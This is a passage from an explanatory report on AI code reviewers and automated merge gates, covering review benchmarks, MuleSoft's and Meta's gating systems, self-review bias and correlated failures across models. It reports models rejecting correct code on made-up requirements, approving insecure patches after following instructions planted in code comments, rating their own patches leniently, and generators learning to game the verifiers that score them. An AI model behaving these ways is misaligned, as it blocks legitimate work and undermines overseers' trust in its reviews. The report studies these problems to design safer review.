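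The model's explanations for the wrong rejections were often plausible but unsupported. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 of these explanations. In about 48%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In 14%, it relied on a requirement it had made up. In another 13%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "greater than" instead of "at least", although the code was correct.

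These rejection rates probably overstate the problem for current reviewers. The models tested are old (the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025), and they had no tools. Some of the requirements may also have more than one reasonable reading, so a few of the rejections may have been defensible. But a company can easily test how asking for a fix affects a newer model's reviews, and it should do so before letting any model block merges.

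Jin and Chen also tried running the model's proposed fix. They overruled the rejection if the original code passed the tests and the fix either behaved identically or broke something. On average, this reduced wrong rejections from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, another of the benchmarks. Wrong acceptances rose slightly in most cases. However, the method relied partly on the benchmarks' own tests, and few real changes come with tests that check the whole requirement.

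### Finding bugs in real changes

CRBugBench is the most informative current test of model reviewers on real changes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built it from 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects and 800 changes to two private repositories at one large company. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of the open-source changes. In the other half, the bug was merged, and the researchers traced a later fix back to the change that introduced the bug.

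The reviewer received the repository as it stood at the time, along with the change and its description, but wasn't told that there was a bug. It returned a ranked list of findings, and three other models voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. The main measure was how often the bug appeared among the top five findings.

Claude Opus 5 did best on the open-source changes, catching 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure matters more for a merge gate because it estimates what a model would add to the existing human review. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

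The average of the two figures is 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Some of this progress came from reporting more:

| Open-source changes in CRBugBench, averaged over both groups | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bug is the top finding | 36% | 42% |
| Known bug is among the top three | 47% | 63% |
| Known bug is among the top five | 48% | 72% |
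| Findings per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |

The newer model found many bugs that the older one missed, but engineers would have almost three times as many findings to read. CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of the other findings were right, so it can't show whether a reviewer is precise enough to block merges. It is still a good test for a reviewer that only comments.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private repositories. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the edit itself, compared with 46% in the open-source changes. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains only a fifth of the gap. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some of the open-source bug fixes during training. Either way, a company with a large private codebase should expect lower recall than the headline figure.

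Across the leading models, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of steps. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, a condition didn't do what the description and a code comment said it should, but every model endorsed the code.

Detection was also worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of files, and bug fixes. The odds of detection for a bug fix were about half those for a new feature of similar size and type. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. Asking for more comprehensive findings raised recall by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more, although Opus 5 gained little. Using several agents raised recall slightly less, at more than five times the cost.

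Other benchmarks give much lower scores, partly because they measure agreement with human reviewers. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned 234 human review comments into tests that failed on the original change and passed on a version that addressed the comment. A coding agent then revised each change using only an AI tool's review. Revisions based on Claude Code's reviews passed 32.1% of the tests, and those based on Codex's reviews passed 20.1%. The four tools tested reached only 41.5% combined.

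Most of these tests check the code for a particular edit instead of running it. In one case, a human reviewer asked for a text field's length limit to be removed. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, so the revision failed the test. Zhang and colleagues inspected 92 of the tools' comments by hand and judged 84% useful. The tools and the human reviewers had often raised different valid concerns. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also reports low recall for existing review tools, which it tested on changes that went through several rounds of revision.

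Extra findings from a model don't necessarily help the reviewers who read them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but did not find more of the serious ones or save any time. A company should therefore measure how many serious problems its reviewers find, and how long they take, with and without the model.

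### Earning the right to block

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects other programs, starts each AI check as advice and lets it block merges only after it has proved accurate. Each check in the system, called Golden Gate, looks for a particular kind of problem. Cazalet, a senior vice president at the company, describes the process in *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*, so this is MuleSoft's account of its own system.

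Engineers first test a check on vulnerable code, clean code and past changes. They run it at least three times on the same changes and count only the findings that recur in a majority of runs. Before a check can block merges, it must have run on at least five repositories, an independent audit must have reviewed a sample of its findings, and 95% of the recurring findings must be correct. New checks only give advice at first, so developers can see and dispute the findings before any stop a merge. Developers and repository owners can still override or roll back a check after it starts blocking merges.

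One check, meant to warn of changes with wide effects, had only 45% precision on 75 changes because it often flagged routine maintenance as a system-wide risk. MuleSoft never showed it to developers. Another check looks for changes that weaken other controls, for example by disabling a security rule or letting the build continue after a failed test. In 30 days it ran on more than 2,200 changes and produced 369 findings, and developers rejected three. Over the same period, all the checks together ran about 77,000 times on more than 14,000 changes, and developers rejected fewer than 0.5% of the findings as false positives.

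The rejection rate has the same weakness as Anthropic's, since developers may not bother to reject a wrong finding. The audited 95% is better evidence, but its strength depends on the sample size, which Cazalet doesn't give. If 19 of 20 audited findings were right, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%, whereas with 190 of 200 it would probably be above 90%.

Repeated runs remove only some false alarms. If a false alarm appears in 30% of runs, it has about a 22% chance of appearing in at least two out of three. If it appears in 90% of runs, the chance is 97%. If a check consistently flags routine maintenance by mistake, the vote won't remove those false alarms, and only the audit can catch them. Cazalet mentions repeated runs only for the testing stage. If a check runs just once on each new change, its precision in daily use may be lower than the audited figure.

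The process also gives more evidence about precision than about recall. That suits a blocking check, because a change still has to pass every other check. The evidence does not justify releasing a change just because Golden Gate found nothing.

### Settling disagreements

When the generator disputes a fault that the reviewer reported, the better-written argument may be wrong. UT Austin recommends settling such disputes with evidence. The generator must answer every finding by changing the code, investigating further or giving a specific reason to reject the finding. The reviewer checks the answer in the next round.

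In the slides' example, a program stores temporary data for several customers, and one customer's data can leak to another. The reviewer complains that no test covers two customers who share a user number. The generator points to an existing test that covers this case and fails on the old code. The reviewer can run that test and withdraw the complaint.

A test can also settle a dispute over the retry rule. If the generator's response is that the payment library already prevents double charges, either the generator or the reviewer can write a test in which the first response is lost. If the test produces two charges, the fault is real and the generator has to fix it. If it produces only one, the gate can dismiss the finding. The test should stay in the project either way, because a later change could cause double charges.

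The test can be wrong, as the generated discount tests were, so somebody has to check that it matches the requirement. If the two models disagree about what the shop wanted, running more code won't settle it, and the person who asked for the discount has to decide.

Many legitimate concerns can't be turned into a failing test. Of the 234 tests that Zhang and colleagues made from human comments, only 42 ran the code and checked its behaviour. Renaming a function may break a program the reviewer can't access, and a fault that depends on rare timing may not appear in a hundred runs. A serious finding should go to a person even if the reviewer can't reproduce the failure.

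The number of rounds needs a limit, because two models can keep revising and objecting indefinitely. If a blocking finding is still unresolved at the limit, the gate should hold the change and give a person the exact claim, the generator's reply and the results of any tests.

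## Keeping the reviewer independent of the system that wrote the code

A test or a person can settle a disagreement between the generator and the reviewer, but when the two agree, usually nobody checks whether they made the same mistake. In the discount example, the shop wanted 10% off orders of $100 or more, and the generator wrote code that took 10% off only the part above $100. A reviewer that misreads the request in the same way will approve the code. Two systems have correlated failures if they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Making the reviewer independent is meant to reduce that correlation.

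### What can differ between writer and reviewer

In traditional software engineering, independent verification requires the organisation that checks the software to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the one that develops it, according to *Definition of IV&V*, a Malaysian government page. These terms come from IEEE 1012, IEEE's standard for verifying systems, software and hardware (IEEE, 2025). Technical independence means the checkers form their own understanding of the problem instead of adopting the developers'. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and report their findings without needing the developers' permission. Financial independence means the developers can't end the checks by cutting the budget.

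With a model reviewer, a company can vary technical independence in finer steps, because it can change the session, the model, the information and the method separately:

| What differs | What this removes | What writer and reviewer still share |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The conversation in which the model wrote the code | The model and the requirement |
| Model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Much of the training data, and the requirement |
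| Information | The generator's own account of the task | The original request |
| Method, such as running tests instead of reading | Faults that are hard to notice by reading | The requirement that supplies the expected results |
| Management and money | Pressure to approve the change | Possibly everything technical |

None of these separations corrects a wrong requirement. If the person who asked for the discount wrote $100 but meant $1,000, every reviewer that trusts the request will approve the wrong code.

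### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses are correlated, the joint miss rate is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where *p* is each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap that chance alone produces, and the second is the extra overlap. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

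| Correlation between misses | Faults both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Reviewers can have correlated misses without influencing each other. Suppose two reviewers never miss the easy half of all faults, and each misses 40% of the hard half. Each then misses 20% of all faults. If they miss hard faults independently of each other, both miss 16% of the hard ones, which is 8% of the total. The variation in difficulty alone gives their misses a correlation of 0.25.

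If the reviewers have different miss rates *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

A weaker second reviewer can be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20% of faults and the second misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.1, both miss 7.8% of faults. That rises to 12% if the second reviewer misses only 20% but the correlation is 0.5.

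Independence also increases false alarms if either reviewer can block a merge. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, together they flag 19% when their false alarms are independent, but only 14.5% when the false alarms have a correlation of 0.5. A company that adds a very different reviewer should expect more false alarms as well as fewer missed faults.

### Leaving the conversation in which the model wrote the code

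The simplest way to get a review is to ask the coding agent, as soon as it finishes, whether its code is right. This also takes little extra compute, because the agent has already processed the conversation and can reuse that work.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the verdict. They had models write patches for SWE-bench, the larger set of open-source programming tasks that SWE-bench Verified is drawn from, and rate how correct each patch was. The model rated the patch in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new conversation where the user's message included the patch. The researchers used the projects' tests to determine which patches worked.

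The researchers summarised the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the next reply and 0.89 in the same reply. The model put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order in a fresh conversation, and 8% or 11% when the patch was part of its own output. The ratings of faulty patches rose most, which is the most harmful error for a merge gate because it can let faulty code through.

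The researchers also planted comments in the code with instructions to write something insecure, such as a database command open to injection. They kept the patches in which the model had followed these instructions and asked it whether to approve them. In one of these tests, the model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation.

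Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference, so hiding the author's name won't remove the bias. In a fresh conversation, average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Moving the code to a new conversation largely avoids the bias. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help.

The bias is easy to overlook in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the prompt presented the patches as Claude's own earlier output. A team that tests on stored code from other sources could therefore conclude that self-review works well, so the test has to use code that the model has just written.

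Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were simple and that they didn't study long working sessions. An AUROC of 0.99 also suggests that the good and bad patches were unusually easy to tell apart, since model reviewers miss many faults in real changes. The drop is convincing evidence of a bias, but its size may differ in a production gate.

A fresh session helped less in a smaller experiment. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors in code and documents that the same model had written. One review in a fresh session reached an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% for one review in the writing session, and chance could easily explain the difference. A second review in the writing session reached only 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh one. The fresh session also lacked the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Perhaps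 the writing conversation makes a model more lenient in its verdicts without making it much worse at listing faults, but neither experiment tests this.

### Does a model favour its own code?

A model in a fresh session might still recognise its own style and prefer it. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested this by showing a model two solutions to a short Python task, one of them its own, and asking which was better without saying who had written them.

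When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared its own solutions with DeepSeek-V3's, it chose its own 75.2% of the time. Its solutions might have been better, so the researchers gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time. The 11.8-point gap measures Claude's preference for its own work. The other pairs of models showed no clear combined self-preference.

Most of Claude's preference was explained by documentation. When only one solution contained a docstring (a written description of what the function does), Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. It also usually chose the documented solution when it judged code written by two other models. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, docstrings and type annotations from all the solutions, gave local variables neutral names and made the formatting uniform. The code still passed the same tests, but Claude's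 preference fell from 11.8 points to −1.1.

The models were also poor at recognising their own code. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed them one solution at a time, the models' balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on its own code and its accuracy on other models' code, so guessing gives 50%.

These results are consistent with the self-attribution study. Khullar and colleagues kept the code the same and changed its place in the conversation, while Barkhordar and Thapa always presented the code in a new conversation. In both studies, the bias came from how the code was presented to the model, which a company can control. However, the solutions in *Style, Not Self* averaged only 7 to 20 lines and most of the models were small, so larger models reviewing longer code may behave differently. A simple trained classifier could also still identify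 the author of most of the cleaned code, so the code still contained identifying information even if the models didn't use it.

A gate that chooses between several candidate fixes could strip comments and formatting before comparing them. This is less suitable for a reviewer looking for faults, because a comment that contradicts the code is often a clue to one.

### Adding a different model

Reviewing code in a fresh session doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model would find errors that the generator's own model misses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts for the experiment. Each of these 30 artifacts contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

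One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain from using both models is 6.7 to 22 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 artifacts with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work in the session in which it wrote it.

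Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both models missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. From these counts, the formula for unequal miss rates gives a correlation of roughly 0.3. Changing the model helped, but the two models still tended to miss the same errors.

On code alone, Claude did better than the outside models. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%), but a larger share of its findings didn't match any planted error, so its F1 was lower (37.2% against 40.7%). The outside models were well ahead on the tutorials, but a company reviewing code should not assume that it would gain 14 points.

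An outside model can also raise false alarms that the generator's model wouldn't. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside models' unmatched findings to the reviewer's training. These were usually claims that a tool or feature did not exist. For example, a reviewer trained before a library's latest release might report that a valid function doesn't exist. Song classified the findings using keywords that nobody validated, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

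The experiment has serious weaknesses. Song is the paper's only author and also wrote the earlier studies that supplied the artifacts and the same-model reviews. The records of those reviews contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Song describes the remaining records as unverified.

A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody audited the results. It could count a finding as a match merely because the finding pointed to the right line. It also compared words in the finding with a Korean description of the error, since all the artifacts were in Korean. In the run behind the headline figure, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found, which would exaggerate the benefit of the mixed pair.

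The headline pairing was also among the best of several. Across the available runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair found more than the best Claude pair, so mixed pairs probably have some advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

A company can choose a second model as a reviewer without knowing why a second model helps. It can give each candidate code containing the faults that its first reviewer missed and count how many the candidate catches. This test favours a model that is both capable and different from the first reviewer, and a model whose only advantage is its low price would score poorly.

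### What independently written programs have in common

Long before AI wrote code, researchers studied whether people who write programs separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two rarely fail on the same input, so the majority is almost always right.

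In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran them on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

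*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the programmers. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

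At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even though different tools had written them in different languages. Many contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs measured the circle that passes through all three points. A much smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle.

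Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Part of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of single-program failures. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, mostly because two of their three members shared a mistake. Voting is good at removing one author's mistake but doesn't help when most of the group has made the same one.

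Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and compared the failures of the rest. On average, 66% of the program pairs for a problem failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. The figure was 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

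The researchers then compared the benefit of voting with what it would be if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of that benefit, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Telling a model to be unconventional barely changed which tests its programs failed, and changing the programming language had a small effect. Asking the same model to review "as a sceptical security expert" may therefore be a poor substitute for using another model, although the study didn't test reviewers.

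Adding a much weaker model for diversity can make the result worse when the majority decides. Groups of five programs from one model solved 94% of the problems, while mixed groups solved 91%, even though voting improved the single-model groups less. More of the programs in the single-model groups probably came from strong models, because more of those models' programs passed the basic tests.

These findings apply only partly to code review. A model that makes the circle mistake when writing may well accept it when reading, so failures in writing are a reasonable warning about failures in review. But a vote needs two of three programs to be right, whereas a single reviewer can expose a fault that all the others missed, provided somebody confirms it. Finding a fault can also be easier than avoiding it. Trębacz and colleagues point out that writing a correct change may require a broad search,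 while showing that a change is wrong may take a single well-chosen check.

Reviewers also all read the same code and can be misled by the same faulty reasoning in it, whereas the N-version programmers in these experiments never saw each other's work. We therefore can't simply use the correlation between programs in the formula for reviewers. Song's estimate of roughly 0.3 comes from actual reviews, but the experiment was much weaker.

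Models may not become more independent as they improve. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

### Changing the information and the method

Hard or ambiguous parts of a specification can mislead every reviewer, and adding more reviewers does little to fix that. Suppose that 10 of every 100 faults come from a misleading description that all reviewers accept. Each reviewer also misses 10 of the other 90 faults, independently of the other reviewers, so its miss rate is 20%. Two reviewers together miss about 11 faults, three miss just over 10, and adding more never brings the total below 10.

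The original request at least gives each reviewer a chance to notice a misreading that the generator's summary would repeat, as with the discount.

The gate should also keep the generator's arguments that its work is good out of the reviewer's prompt. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code and added cues to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or a statement that one piece was a refined version. The models' choices shifted towards the piece the cue favoured, although the code was unchanged. Even a distracting addition to the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on generated tests from 77% to 63%. A generator's note that it has "carefully verified and corrected" a patch could have a similar effect on a reviewer.

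It is less clear whether a reviewer should sometimes work without the request, so that it examines the code on its own merits. In Song's cross-model experiment, withholding the request left GPT-5.4's overall F1 almost unchanged and slightly raised the scores of the two Gemini models, but nobody tested those gains for significance. The experiment also planted its errors by altering finished work, and a reader could find many of them without seeing the request, but a reviewer can't catch a misread requirement without knowing the requirement.

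Checking code with a different method can remove more of the error that the generator and reviewer share than having another reviewer read it. A compiler, for example, shares no training data with the generator. A test's expected results must still come from the original request.

The company can also adapt N-version programming to check small, well-defined functions. It can ask a second model to write the function from the request without seeing the existing code, then run both versions on many inputs. If the second model understands the discount correctly, the two versions will disagree on a $200 order, one charging $180 and the other $190. A person can then decide which price is right without reading either program. If both models misread the request in the same way, the versions will agree and the check will miss the error.

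### Does the reviewer need a different supplier?

On 16 June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, whose products both write and review code. The next day CodeRabbit, which sells code review, published Xu and Ye's *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence* (2026). They argue that the company supplying the code generator should not also supply the reviewer. They note that Cursor's reviewer defaults to the same family of models that writes its code, so the reviewer and the generator may share the same assumptions.

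Xu and Ye also compare review to financial auditing. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, American law required companies to separate the external auditor from the accountant. Xu and Ye say SOC 2, a framework that many business customers expect their suppliers to follow, applies a similar separation to software, so whoever writes a change shouldn't also approve and release it without independent review.

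The comparison supports separate approval, but not necessarily a separate supplier, because managerial independence depends more on who controls the review rules than on who sells the tools. A company can buy the code generator and the reviewer from one vendor and still require an engineer outside the project to approve the change. It can also buy the reviewer from another vendor but let the generator's owner switch it off.

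The technical figures in Xu and Ye's argument are also weaker evidence than they look. They cite a 64.5% average failure rate when models try to correct their own errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song explains that this figure comes from 14 open-source models without step-by-step reasoning, which failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when given them as external input. That supports using a fresh session for review, which a company can do without changing supplier. Xu and Ye also report that generated code passed 9 to 17 percentage points more often when models of the same family tested it. This is a reason to have someone else write the tests, but it doesn't measure how well a model reviews code.

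A review tool from a different supplier may use the same model that wrote the code. Xu and Ye say that CodeRabbit combines several models and can continue if one provider is unavailable, but they don't name the models. If one of them also wrote the change, the reviewer comes from a separate supplier but still relies partly on the model it is meant to check. Buyers should ask which models will review their code and whether the supplier can change them without notice.

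OpenAI, by contrast, defends using the same underlying model for its Codex generator and reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex-written code, although in a recall test it found fewer of the known faults in that code than in human-written code.

The known faults in that recall test came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier OpenAI reviewer. The test therefore couldn't measure the most worrying kind of overlap, which is faults that OpenAI's models consistently overlook. The lower recall on Codex-written code may understate the problem, although it may also have a harmless cause, such as Codex working on different tasks.

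Training can also link the reviewer to the generator. Trębacz and colleagues check generated code automatically while training the generator. They warn against using the same verifier for training and everyday review, because a generator can learn to produce whatever its verifier scores highly. They also watch for signs that the model has learned to avoid its own checks, but say that no clean measurement of this exists. A reviewer that was not used in the generator's training has an advantage, regardless of who sells it.

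Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, and neither has published the comparison that would settle the technical question. That comparison would give the same AI-written changes, with known faults from several sources, to two equally capable reviewers, one from the code generator's supplier and one from another company. If the outside reviewer caught many faults that the supplier's reviewer missed, CodeRabbit's argument would be much stronger. Without that result, the evidence favours adding a strong second model for important changes, but doesn't show that every company needs a second supplier.

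### What to separate first

Every model review should take place in a fresh session, including any review after the generator revises the change. Starting a fresh session takes little effort and avoids a bias that experiments have measured. The reviewer should receive the change, the original request and access to the repository, but not the conversation that produced the code.

Any further money is usually best spent on checks that don't depend on a model's reading of the code, especially tests whose expected results come from the person who asked for the change. These tests take people time to write, so a company may reserve them for changes where a wrong result would matter.

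A second model is worth adding when a change is risky enough, or an incident expensive enough, to justify another review. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second then catches an extra 8% of all faults. If its review costs $20 and an incident costs $50,000, it pays for itself on changes with more than a 0.5% chance of causing an incident. At the rates implied by Meta's best risk model, that would be roughly the riskiest 10% of changes. If an incident would cost $1 million, as in the permission-check example, the break-even risk falls to 0.025%. The second model should be about as capable as the first and should be tested on the company's own code.

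For payments, permissions and other changes where one failure could be very expensive, a person who isn't responsible for delivering the change should have the final say. IEEE's verification standard likewise bases its requirements on a system's integrity level, which reflects how serious a failure would be. The reviewer needs enough time to check the change and the authority to block it, and the team waiting for the change shouldn't control either. How a company gives the reviewer the right to block a merge depends on the code host's settings.

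Buying a reviewer from a separate supplier makes most sense if a customer or regulator requires it, or if the company can't control the model, rules and updates of the reviewer that came with its code generator. Before buying one for technical reasons, a company should confirm that the new reviewer uses a different model and catches faults that the current one misses.

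## Deciding which changes may merge without a person

A company with a risk score, tests and a model reviewer still needs a rule for deciding which changes can merge on the results of these checks alone and which must wait for a person. Meta has published an unusually detailed account of its rule, in which Adams and colleagues describe a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). At its busiest, RADAR reviewed 25,000 changes in a day.

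### One change on its way through RADAR

Meta's RACER tool gives routine coding tasks to an AI agent, which might, for example, propose deleting a function that no other code uses. Each kind of task, such as removing unused code or moving code to a new framework, has a runbook, which is a prepared prompt with instructions and limits. At the time of the study, about 3,000 RACER changes merged each week, 59% without human revisions.

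RADAR first checks the template's record. Over the past 60 days, the template must have produced a minimum number of merged changes, with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Meta also keeps a list of banned templates, which have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. A template with a word such as "test" in its name can't use the automatic route either, because Meta doesn't want AI to alter its test infrastructure unsupervised.

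Even the smallest edit goes to a person if it changes open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, or code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on corporate financial reporting.

If the unused function is elsewhere, RADAR looks up the change's Diff Risk Score, which comes from a model trained on past incidents. The change must be among the safest 50% (P50) if its template has a strong safety record, and among the safest 20% (P20) otherwise.

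A model reviewer then reads the change and classifies each edit as safe or risky. Deleting unused code, adding log messages and reformatting are safe. Logic errors, large structural changes and ways around a login check are risky, and a single risky edit sends the whole change to a person. To merge without human review, a change also needs a confidence rating of at least 8 out of 10 from the model. Adams and colleagues don't report whether changes rated 8 fail less often than changes rated 6, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much protection this cut-off gives.

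They also describe the reviewer's task in two ways. In one passage, every edit must be of a safe type. In another, the reviewer may also approve edits that change what the program does, if it judges them correct and low-risk. The second rule is much looser, because it relies on a model to recognise correct code.

The paper lists "deterministic validation" as a further stage but doesn't describe it as a separate step for AI-written changes. RACER runs verification steps before it submits a change, and retries if the build, a test or an analyser reports an error.

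Finally, the change waits for a set period before it merges, and a person can still reject it during that time. Adams and colleagues don't report the length of this delay or the number of objections. Thousands of changes pass through each day, so most probably merge without anyone looking at them. The delay is more useful if the system notifies the team that owns the code of what will merge and when.

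This process can miss a harmful edit that looks like routine cleanup. RACER's tasks include simplifying complicated code, and a template for that task could easily produce the faulty permission edit from the earlier example, which replaced "and" with "or". The template may have a clean record, and the edit is only four lines long. If the risk score is also low enough to pass, the model reviewer has to detect that the edit weakens access control. It will approve the change if it misclassifies the edit as cleanup that leaves behaviour unchanged.

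### Four sources, four sets of rules

RADAR asks for different evidence depending on who or what produced the change:

| | Fixed transformation | AI-generated transformation | AI task template | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta approves in advance | The transformation itself | Its configuration | The template and its 60-day record | The author's role and experience |
| Does a model review each change? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
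| Default risk threshold | None | P20 | P50 for trusted templates, otherwise P20 | P5 |
| Daily limit | No | No | Yes | No |

A fixed transformation is a program that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, such as replacing an old function call with a new one. A person can examine the program once, and RADAR then accepts everything it produces. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake the reviewer misses will appear in every change. An AI-generated transformation may produce a different edit in each file, so RADAR has to check every change.

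The threshold is strictest for changes written by people. By default, these must be among the safest 5%, and the author must belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to failures. A change that passes can merge at once, with a person reviewing it afterwards. If it then meets RADAR's stricter criteria too, it needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

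Adams and colleagues justify separate rules by saying that human and bot changes differ in risk and volume. Another reason to treat a template more leniently than a person is that it makes the same kind of change repeatedly, so its record is evidence about the next one. An engineer's changes may vary more, from fixing a spelling mistake to rewriting a payment rule. But the boundary between human and bot changes is blurred, because engineers also submit AI-written code. The same deletion could qualify at P50 if it came from a trusted template but need P5 if an engineer submitted it.

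About 26% of changes passed the first stage of the human route, although only the safest 5% should qualify by default. Perhaps many organisations within Meta chose looser thresholds, or the 26% was calculated only from changes that had already passed some of the checks.

A 60-day record is limited evidence of a template's safety because incidents are so rare. In Meta's earlier test of its risk score, about 0.17% of changes caused incidents. At that rate, a template of average risk would have a 60% chance of causing no incidents in 300 changes. Showing with 95% confidence that a template is safer than average would take nearly 1,800 changes without an incident. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes that Meta requires. Reverts are more common than incidents, so the revert rate is probably more useful for judging a new template.

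The daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes per template, reduces the damage if a template's safety record turns out to be misleading. If engineers notice a faulty template after two days, they have at most 20 changes to undo at the lowest limit and 4,000 at the highest. Meta raises the limit only for templates with established safety records, but a higher limit makes any later failure larger.

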